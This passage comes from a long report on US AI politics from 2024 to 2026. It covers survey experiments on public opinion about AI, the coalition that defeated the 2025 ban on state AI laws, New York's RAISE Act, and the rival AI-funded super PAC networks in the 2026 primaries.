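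The researchers measure polarisation as 4 × O × P, where O is the share of optimists and P the share of pessimists. The score is 1 if the public splits evenly into two camps and 0 if one camp is empty. Before the speeches, people's opinions scored 0.33, excluding those who had none. Among people who later signed a Change.org petition, 12 per cent chose the optimistic one and 36 per cent the pessimistic one, for a score of only 0.17. Most of the others chose a "balanced" petition, an option that sounds sensible to nearly anybody and that real campaigns seldom offer. The score also falls when one camp is much larger than the other, so a low score is compatible with broad public agreement that AI is a problem.

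The other part of the explanation is policy. The speeches slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, but by about the same amount whichever speech people read. A centre-left party therefore couldn't count on fear of AI to build support for higher unemployment benefits. Battiston and colleagues also cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers won fewer votes when the threat was automation than when it was immigration or offshoring. Since nobody yet knew who would lose from AI, parties could not tell which voters to appeal to. The researchers conclude that waiting was probably the right strategy for populist parties, though they worry that voters who want action and see none will give up on politics.

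This account fits the autumn of 2024 well, but the experiment can't show that these were the parties' actual reasons for keeping quiet. A party might equally have done so because so few voters named AI as a priority, or because technology companies were generous donors. A bigger limitation is that the politician was invented. People often take their views on a new subject from leaders they already trust, and a speech with no name or party attached leaves out that influence. If a president and an opposition leader took opposite sides on AI, opinion might split in a way this experiment could not detect.

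### Whom people think AI helps or harms

A rival view is that the divisions already exist and a politician need only use them. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based this view on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. YouGov ran the survey in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). This part of their research did not randomly assign respondents to groups. Respondents were asked what they thought AI would do to wages, hiring, prices and product quality, and whether it would help workers or replace them.

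The researchers then used latent class analysis to look for hidden groups of people who answer in similar ways. The method assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few types, each with its own chance of giving each answer. A computer searches for the type sizes and chances that best reproduce all the answers. An invented example with two types shows how the method then sorts people.

| | Type A | Type B |
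|---|---|---|
| Share of the public | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of saying AI will replace workers | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of saying AI will lower wages | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of saying AI will raise prices | 60% | 30% |

Suppose a woman says yes to the first two statements and no to the third. The chance of being type A and giving those answers is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.115. For type B it is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.025. The probability that she is type A is therefore 0.115 ÷ (0.115 + 0.025), about 82 per cent. The calculation doesn't use her age, income or party, so the researchers can check afterwards whether the types correlate with them.

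Borwein and colleagues settled on four types. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, "substituters" expect it to replace them, "skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" have not made up their minds. The computer finds the patterns, but researchers use their judgement to choose how many types to keep and what to call them.

Substituters were more likely to want taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration, while complementers preferred measures that help people adapt, such as retraining. The types also predicted how people would vote, along existing party lines. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. But a one-time survey can't show whether people chose a party because of their beliefs about AI or, more plausibly in 2023, adopted beliefs about AI that fit the party they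 already supported.

Other results suggest that agreement across parties is at least as strong. The same team randomly assigned about 6,000 Americans and Canadians to see scenarios in which workers lost jobs to either AI or offshoring. When the cause was AI, people in every party preferred retraining, according to Northeastern University, where Magistro works.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Participants chose between pairs of made-up proposals whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affected the choice. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, and left–right ideology made no difference to this preference. Americans also preferred safety,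 and they preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies.

These findings can be reconciled, since people on the left and right may want AI to be safe in roughly equal numbers and still disagree about automation taxes and immigration, which the parties fought over long before ChatGPT. The state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed in 2021 also agreed more about the risks than about the remedies. A politician who wanted to divide voters over AI would probably have to do it through the choice of remedy.

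### A pope, a senator and three men in technology

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, tested messages from people already arguing about AI. The institute had campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws, so it had a stake in the results. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes its survey of almost 6,200 voters, which combined a national sample with samples from six mostly Republican states. Respondents read five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names.

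| Speaker | Main point | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI should show moral discernment and reverence for life | 60% | Not reported |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms working people and enriches a powerful elite | 44% | Not reported |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser | Government should clear away red tape so that American companies win | 35% | 21% |
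| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

Toscano and Stone conclude that praise of AI has limited appeal, and that politicians may endorse Andreessen's view "at their peril". The figures support the first claim more than the second. Altman's statement had twice as many supporters as opponents. It's also hard to disagree with the pope, who asked only that people who build AI be good. Hawley's 44 per cent is more impressive because his statement was so harsh.

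The quotations differ in length, tone and subject, so nobody can tell which feature persuaded people. Respondents also read them without the speakers' names. A Democrat who agreed with Hawley's words might have rejected them on learning they were his, just as support for SB 1047 fell in AIPI's September 2024 poll when respondents heard which famous people were on each side.

The institute says that it worded its questions as neutrally as possible and that some respondents accused it of favouring the industry. A few angry complaints are weak evidence of balance, but the survey also includes a result that doesn't help the cause. When asked what worried them about their children's future, 38 per cent of parents chose AI's effect on job prospects, behind health (51 per cent), crime (50 per cent) and the quality of education (47 per cent).

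### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which AI's threats to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise, while extinction did worst in every demographic group. It offers several psychological reasons for the weak response to extinction. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and can't easily see themselves in a story about the end of the species, whereas a parent can picture a daughter using a chatbot.

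Researchers who study AI's present harms, and politicians such as Zoe Lofgren in the SB 1047 fight, have worried that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who read news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which remained much higher throughout. A coalition of people with different fears about AI therefore need not worry that one partner's message will reduce concern about another's, at least when the message is a headline.

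A longer argument can change views more with the right audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares argued that unchecked AI development would probably kill everyone and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disaster rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. The average rose by only 6 points, because most people didn't change their answer. Those who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

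This is weak evidence about voters. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Half the audience of about 180 is missing from the results. But it shows how message tests can mislead, because they report the average response and political money comes from the people who respond most strongly. Suppose 100,000 people hear each of two messages. The one about jobs persuades 500 of them to give $20, and the one about extinction persuades ten to give $5,000. The jobs message wins 50 times as many donors but raises a fifth as much money. Olson's footnote about utopian movements allowed for this kind of donor. So a campaign might sensibly talk about extinction to possible donors and about jobs and children to everyone else. Opponents would call that two-faced, with some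 justification if the advertisements hid what the donors wanted.

In March 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, tested advertisements about AI in a survey of 6,594 people. One script claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75 per cent of American jobs within five years, and the firm measured how far it moved people towards Democratic candidates. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally friendly to the industry, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that no credible research supports the claim, and it is right. The test shows how well a false claim works, but not what a campaign could achieve with an accurate one or what would happen once an opponent pointed out the error.

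### Saying and signing

Nearly all these results rely on what people said in surveys, but Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people acted. At the end of the questionnaire, they gave everyone who had promised to sign a petition a link to it. Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample had promised, but only 320 people, about 3 per cent of the sample, signed. That is roughly one in 15 of those who had promised.

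Some of that drop came from the survey procedure. The polling company wouldn't allow the link to appear next to the question, so people reached it only after several more pages, when most probably wanted to finish and get paid. Signing also meant visiting another website and giving a name after an anonymous survey. But a real campaign faces similar obstacles, and usually worse ones. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3 per cent of the American population would be 6.8 million signatures. That seems far too optimistic, because it assumes that every American would receive the link after a paid 15-minute lesson on AI.

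The missing signatures also weaken the main result. Change.org did not show which speech each signer had read, so the 3-point drops in the table are drops in promises to sign, not in signatures. Even a complete record would not have settled whether signatures fell too. If people in the control group signed at the average rate, about 93 of them did. A 3-point drop from a 45 per cent promise rate is a fall of one-fifteenth, and the same proportional fall in signatures would mean about six fewer in a group of that size, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

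A second set of experiments raises a more serious doubt about message testing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, in which chatbots tried to change people's opinions or get them to act, for instance by signing real petitions or giving money to charity. The chatbots were effective, raising petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on opinions did not correlate with their effects on actions. All eight strategies designed to get people to act worked better than the strategy that was best at changing minds.

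If the same holds for campaigns on AI, a test that ranks messages by how far they shift opinion could recommend the wrong one. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* may be right that jobs and children are the strongest subjects, but a ranking of what people find persuasive can't establish that. The same finding also suggests why the pessimistic speech failed to win signatures. It explained why AI was a threat and then promised that a politician would deal with it, which gave the reader nothing to do. A speech that asked for a signature might have done better. Signing a petition still takes little effort compared with other political acts, and Reny and colleagues found that after mass shootings, petition signatures rose sharply while donations barely rose.

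### One message, read once, in 2024

The speeches' effects did not last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, and either event could have outweighed the effect of a three-paragraph speech. About half of those questioned said they had become more politically active on AI or soon would, though mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues. A real campaign would repeat its message for months, which none of these experiments tested.

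Most of these experiments also did not test what happens when two sides argue. Voters in a contested race hear that AI will take their jobs and also that regulation will hand the future to China. The closest test in Battiston and colleagues' experiment was a balanced speech, which gave the case for each side and left people 3.5 points less willing to sign. In AIPI's poll with Dean Ball, support for SB 1047 also shrank as people heard more arguments. Both results suggest that competing ads would calm people down more than stir them up, though a single politician weighing both sides is much milder than opposing ads from two super PACs.

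Public opinion has also changed since then. In the autumn of 2024, 29 per cent of Battiston and colleagues' respondents gave no clear view on how AI and automation were affecting jobs, and this group accounted for the fall in willingness to sign. If fewer people are undecided now, a reassuring speech should have less effect. By 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49 per cent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area, and 41 per cent of those in work were at least somewhat worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. AI later rose among voters' priorities.

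No dataset yet follows Americans' beliefs about AI at work over several years. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Magistro's grant to build one, with four more YouGov surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. The surveys should show whether the four types are becoming party positions, but they won't include a petition to sign.

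## 2025: the alliance that stopped a ban on state AI laws

Survey experiments can't show whether people with different fears about AI will act together. In May 2025 House Republicans gave them a reason to, by proposing to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

### How the ban entered the budget bill

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put one into his party's budget bill the next year, as Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* reports. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decision systems, without setting federal rules in their place. General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have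 applied. The committee approved it by 29 votes to 24, and the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she hadn't known the ban was in the bill when she voted for it.

Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because, under the "reconciliation" procedure, such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Provisions in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so in June Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million of new broadband grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put the existing $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

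Supporters of the ban made the familiar argument against having fifty sets of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations wrote to senators that states and cities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and that even states without AI laws would get products built to satisfy the states that had them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's David Sacks backed the ban, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). American Edge, a group that Meta funds, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the ban.

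### Who opposed it, and why

The ban threatened so many state laws that many organised groups had something to lose. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress to oppose it. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Members of the alliance had different reasons for opposing the ban, and Cantwell's staff gathered some of them in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

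| Opponents | Main reason |
|---|---|
| State legislators and 17 Republican governors | Congress would take away their power and cancel laws they had just passed |
| 40 state attorneys general, from both parties | They enforce those laws |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm children, and pornographic deepfakes |
| Dockworkers' and Teamsters' unions | Automation, with no state protection for workers |
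| Musicians' and writers' allies | State laws against copying a performer's voice or face |
| Consumer and civil rights groups | Software that sets rents or decides who gets benefits |
| Populist conservatives | Distrust of technology companies, which they accuse of censoring them |
| AI safety groups, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | AI could change the world within a few years, and no federal plan existed |

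Some conservatives also had religious objections. Joe Allen, who works on former Trump adviser Steve Bannon's podcast, told the journalist Nicky Woolf that building a machine greater than the human mind was among the most "blasphemous endeavors". For *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf also spoke to Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas. Her state's legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years, so it could not have repaired the damage from a ban before then.

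By early June, child-safety groups and groups worried about advanced AI were sharing work. Mothers Against Media Addiction, Common Sense Media, Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Transparency Coalition jointly organised the state legislators' letter, which took more effort than signing it would have. On 30 June, Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI and the Young People's Alliance headed another letter with more than 130 signatories. That week the NAACP and a teachers' union also signed a letter alongside the Minnesota Family Council, a conservative Christian group. There is much less evidence that Bannon's circle coordinated with any of these groups before the last weekend.

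### A compromise that lasted a day

The ban threatened two causes important to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee: children's online safety and the Nashville music industry. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn also hoped Cruz would then advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to *Politico*.

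The exemption applied only if the state law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Late that evening, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that this condition probably applied to every exempt law on the list, partly because a comma separated it from the last item. The burden of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against AI copies of their voices, falls almost entirely on AI companies. A court could easily find that burden disproportionate, and the law Blackburn wanted to save would lose its exemption. Even if a court disagreed, companies could sue every time a state tried to enforce such a law.

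R Street defended the deal, saying it simply named more kinds of law that would be exempt. This persuaded few opponents. Common Sense Media objected that Blackburn and Cruz had written the new language without consulting it, and ARI repeated the point about the ELVIS Act. Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, told listeners that lobbyists had left a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

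Late on Monday Blackburn dropped the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the ban. She said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz gave up and supported the amendment too, and early on 1 July the Senate passed it 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

The final vote makes the alliance look stronger than it was, because most Republicans switched only once the ban was lost. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to delete the ban, they needed four Republicans for a majority. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, so Blackburn's change of mind would have supplied the fourth vote, though other Republicans may also have been ready to join them.

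### Who deserves the credit

Accounts of the victory differ on who deserves credit. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits conservatives, including the Heritage Foundation, Republican governors and Davis, who said he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. The Verge gives a similar account, drawn largely from Davis and Bannon themselves, who had an interest in making their part sound decisive. TIME (2025) stresses the criticism Blackburn heard from the children's safety movement.

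Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives AI safety groups a lot of credit and argues that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. But it describes the result as a win for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, because Blackburn was willing to accept the ban as long as she believed children and musicians were exempt. It argues that a ban covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

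These accounts are more compatible than their emphases suggest. Arnold and Bullock found the flaw on Sunday night, advocacy groups took their analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and Davis and Bannon used much the same point to prompt angry phone calls from voters Blackburn needed. Nobody can show that any one of these steps would have been enough. Transformer's narrower point is still convincing. The AI safety groups contributed lawyers, staff and contacts, but other people's fears moved Blackburn.

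### The ban returns

In November 2025 the Trump administration tried again to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. The alliance reassembled within days. Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*. Thirty-six attorneys general also objected, and Congress left the ban out of the bill.

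Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. He also called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules but not state child-safety laws, the issue over which Cruz had lost his deal.

A president cannot repeal state laws, and no court had upheld the order's approach by late November 2026. Some states still backed down. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado businesses had wanted that law changed since 2024, so the lawsuits were probably only part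 of the reason.

Utah is a clearer case of White House opposition stopping a state AI bill despite the alliance's win in Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, introduced a bill to require safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections at large AI developers. A House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

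### What happened to New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own AI safety bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. It would have required developers that had spent more than $100 million on training models to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Fines would have gone up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

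Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, for the rest of the year. Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors helped found that summer, made Bores its first target in November. Hochul signed the act in late December, days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version took most of its text from California's SB 53, dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

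But the result was still stricter than California's law, SB 53, in some ways. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and a New York agency can write more detailed rules. The agency's power matters because a company can satisfy SB 53 with a very thin document. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives xAI's "barebones" safety framework as an example.

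### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

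No earlier public document on AI had brought together people so far apart politically. This was possible partly because the statement did not say who would enforce the ban, how they would recognise superintelligence before somebody built it, or what would happen to a company that ignored the ban. Bannon could sign because he distrusts technology billionaires, and Bengio because he thinks humans may lose control of AI. Neither had to accept the other's reasons or agree with Rice about how much power a federal regulator should have.

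A later letter made a more specific demand and had a much narrower group of signers. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to have the government test and approve powerful AI models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). One signer, Brendan Steinhauser, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on both left and right. The group was kept narrow partly on purpose, since a letter to Trump from his own supporters is more useful without Democrats on it. Trump backed out of signing an AI order that week. The order he later signed set up only voluntary testing of models' hacking abilities, led by the National Security Agency.

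### Blocking a law and writing one

By 2026, an obvious criticism of this alliance was that it could block legislation but not pass it. This was partly because of the number of Senate votes required. Four Republican senators were enough to remove the moratorium, but the alliance's own bill would have needed 13 to reach 60 votes, then a majority in a Republican House and the signature of a president who opposed it. The four who mattered in 2025 were also not all likely to support such a bill. Paul, a libertarian, dislikes federal regulation of most things, so he could vote to protect the states' power to regulate AI without wanting Congress to regulate it.

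Agreeing on a proposal is also harder than blocking one. Members of a blocking coalition need only think, each for their own reasons, that the proposal is worse than what they have now, while members of a proposing coalition have to accept the same text. Congress can also offer one member of a proposing coalition a deal that hurts another.

It made two such offers in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and submit to licensed auditors, with fines of $1 million per violation. That was close to what AI safety groups had wanted from SB 1047. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

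Bullock called the bill the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good. He argued that when courts apply a clause overriding state laws, they tend to look at what a state law does rather than how it describes itself. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same logic, a state law on children's chatbots could fall if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock thought that most AI safety groups and child-safety groups would support the bill or stay neutral if the clause clearly covered only state laws on catastrophic risk.

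In the second offer, by contrast, the White House and Blackburn discussed overriding some state AI laws in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses. Children's groups were uneasy about the trade, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

| Who | What they wanted in 2026 |
|---|---|
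| Bannon and other Trump supporters | Government approval of powerful models |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Federal audits, with states still in the lead |
| Demand Progress and Check My Ads, critics of technology companies | The draft's safety proposals without the override |
| Teachers' and flight attendants' unions | Rejection of the draft, a "hard no" |
| 203 state legislators from both parties | No override, and responsible AI rules |
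| Blackburn | Protection for children and performers, with some override |

These demands differ, but all except Blackburn's would keep state laws in place. If the partners had been allied only for convenience, at least one group should have taken a deal by now. The Alliance for Secure AI had the most to gain from the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and Steinhauser defended the draft's audits, but he told the *Washington Examiner* that he still wanted states to lead. This is some evidence that the partners had come to share a belief about who should regulate AI. It isn't strong evidence, because the drafting gave them little reason to trust either offer, and by December no final version had forced them to choose.

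Obernolte and Trahan then tried to meet the objections. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override state law on only three subjects: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a single national standard. The bill would not override state protections for children, so it comes fairly close to the narrow ban that Transformer thought would pass, though it adds federal rules that the 2025 ban lacked. It had not become law by December 2026.

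In November Trahan proposed going further and letting states keep any rule stricter than the federal one. That would satisfy most of the alliance, but Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He wanted a federal law mainly to make the rules uniform, so the change that would hold the alliance together could lead him to abandon the bill.

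The criticism is wrong outside Congress. California, New York and Illinois all passed AI safety laws after SB 1047 failed. The Illinois law, which legislators passed in May 2026, requires the outside audits that California had dropped. Bullock doubts that the state can police auditors whom the AI companies choose and pay. Democrats ran all three states, which made agreement much easier. Congress has also passed narrower laws, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act against sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. That law had support from both parties and Melania Trump, but it dealt with one harm and required little of the companies that build AI models.

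Passing a bill like Trahan's would be harder than deleting the moratorium. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so the bill would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. Four Republicans could also have deleted the moratorium, but to pass this bill they would have to vote for federal regulation.

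## August 2025 to June 2026: two rival donor networks and the primaries

While lobbyists and advocates fought over preemption, donors on both sides were funding efforts to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers want one light federal standard for AI, launched in August 2025. Two former members of Congress then founded Public First, which supports stronger safeguards and letting states keep their laws. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put AI committees' spending on the 2026 elections at more than $50 million by late June. About half of that money went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where most of it supported the losing candidate.

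### How the two networks work

Like Fairshake, each network has a lead super PAC, a second for Democratic races and a third for Republican races. Each also has a 501(c)(4) group. Splitting the super PACs by party lets one present itself to Republican primary voters as purely Republican while another helps Democrats. Leading the Future also took on Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, as one of its two leaders.

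The spending figures below come from Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of Molly White's tracker, and the cash figures come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
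| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic one |
| Spent for or against candidates by early July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Cash on 30 June 2026 | $31.5 million in the lead super PAC | About $2.1 million in all three super PACs |

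Both networks publicly support a federal AI law, but they disagree about whether it should override state laws. Leading the Future wants federal rules to replace stricter state ones, while Public First opposes any override unless Congress first passes something stronger. Vlasto, of Leading the Future, calls for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails" that protects children, creates jobs and keeps America ahead of China. Public First also wants more openness from AI companies and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Public First Action accuses its rival of privately fighting all regulation, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

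Each side describes itself as a response to the other. Adam Kovacevich, the industry advocate who had predicted the SB 1047 veto, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. Public First's founders say they were responding to Leading the Future.

### Four cheques

Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that Leading the Future had $100 million in backing. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its federal filing for August to December 2025, lists only four contributions, totaling $50.1 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which counts as a gift from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The other $100,000 came from a company connected to the AI firm Perplexity. The committee reported no money from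 donors too small to list by name, and earned $210,579 in bank interest.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026. The network then announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the lead super PAC had received only $75.5 million by 31 March. Part of the gap is money raised by the network's nonprofits, which would not appear in the super PAC's filings. NOTUS reported that the network's previous claim, of $125 million for 2025, included such money. Some of the gap may also be pledges. In February the group said it had $70 million in hand and tens of millions more "committed", according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Nobody outside the network can tell how much of the roughly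 $65 million difference it has actually received.

This affects the totals that journalists and campaigners quote. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours stricter limits on political money, says in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million before the midterms. Leading the Future's claimed $140 million and Anthropic's $40 million add up to exactly $180 million, so the estimate probably relies on Leading the Future's claim.

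It also names OpenAI among the donors. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, and Brockman describes his gifts as personal. Federal contractors may not give to federal campaigns or super PACs, which is one reason company names rarely appear in these filings. The law does not stop a contractor's president from giving his own money, but voters can reasonably wonder how much the distinction between personal and company giving means when he gives $12.5 million.

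### What Anthropic gave, and on what terms

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Public First Action may not spend either gift on efforts to elect or defeat any candidate.

For two months, most reporters thought Public First could spend Anthropic's gift on elections. Anthropic's February announcement said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention a restriction (Anthropic, 2026). Birnbaum's Bloomberg article presented it as money for candidates. In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions by federal contractors, and a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had barred its use in federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argued that the confusion had helped Public First by making it look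 as if a rich company was behind its campaign advertisements. When Anthropic announced the second gift, it said both gifts excluded federal, state and local races (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic did not pay for Public First's election advertising, but its gifts probably made more of that advertising possible. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to spend less than half its budget on elections. If Public First Action spends $20 million of Anthropic's money on public education, it can spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on candidates and stay within that limit. Those donors also no longer have to pay for the educational work.

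Education and electioneering are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It could count as education because it did not tell anyone how to vote. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer too, so both sides evidently found his views on AI acceptable.

Public First Action has not said who gave most of the money that did not come from Anthropic. Before Anthropic's second gift, the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. If that is accurate, unnamed donors had supplied about three-quarters of the money. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. Anthropic may be the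 largest single donor, but the description does not fit these totals or the terms of the gifts.

### Staff of AI companies

Most of the pro-safety donors whose names are public work in AI. Public First's lead super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Dario Amodei gave $1 million.

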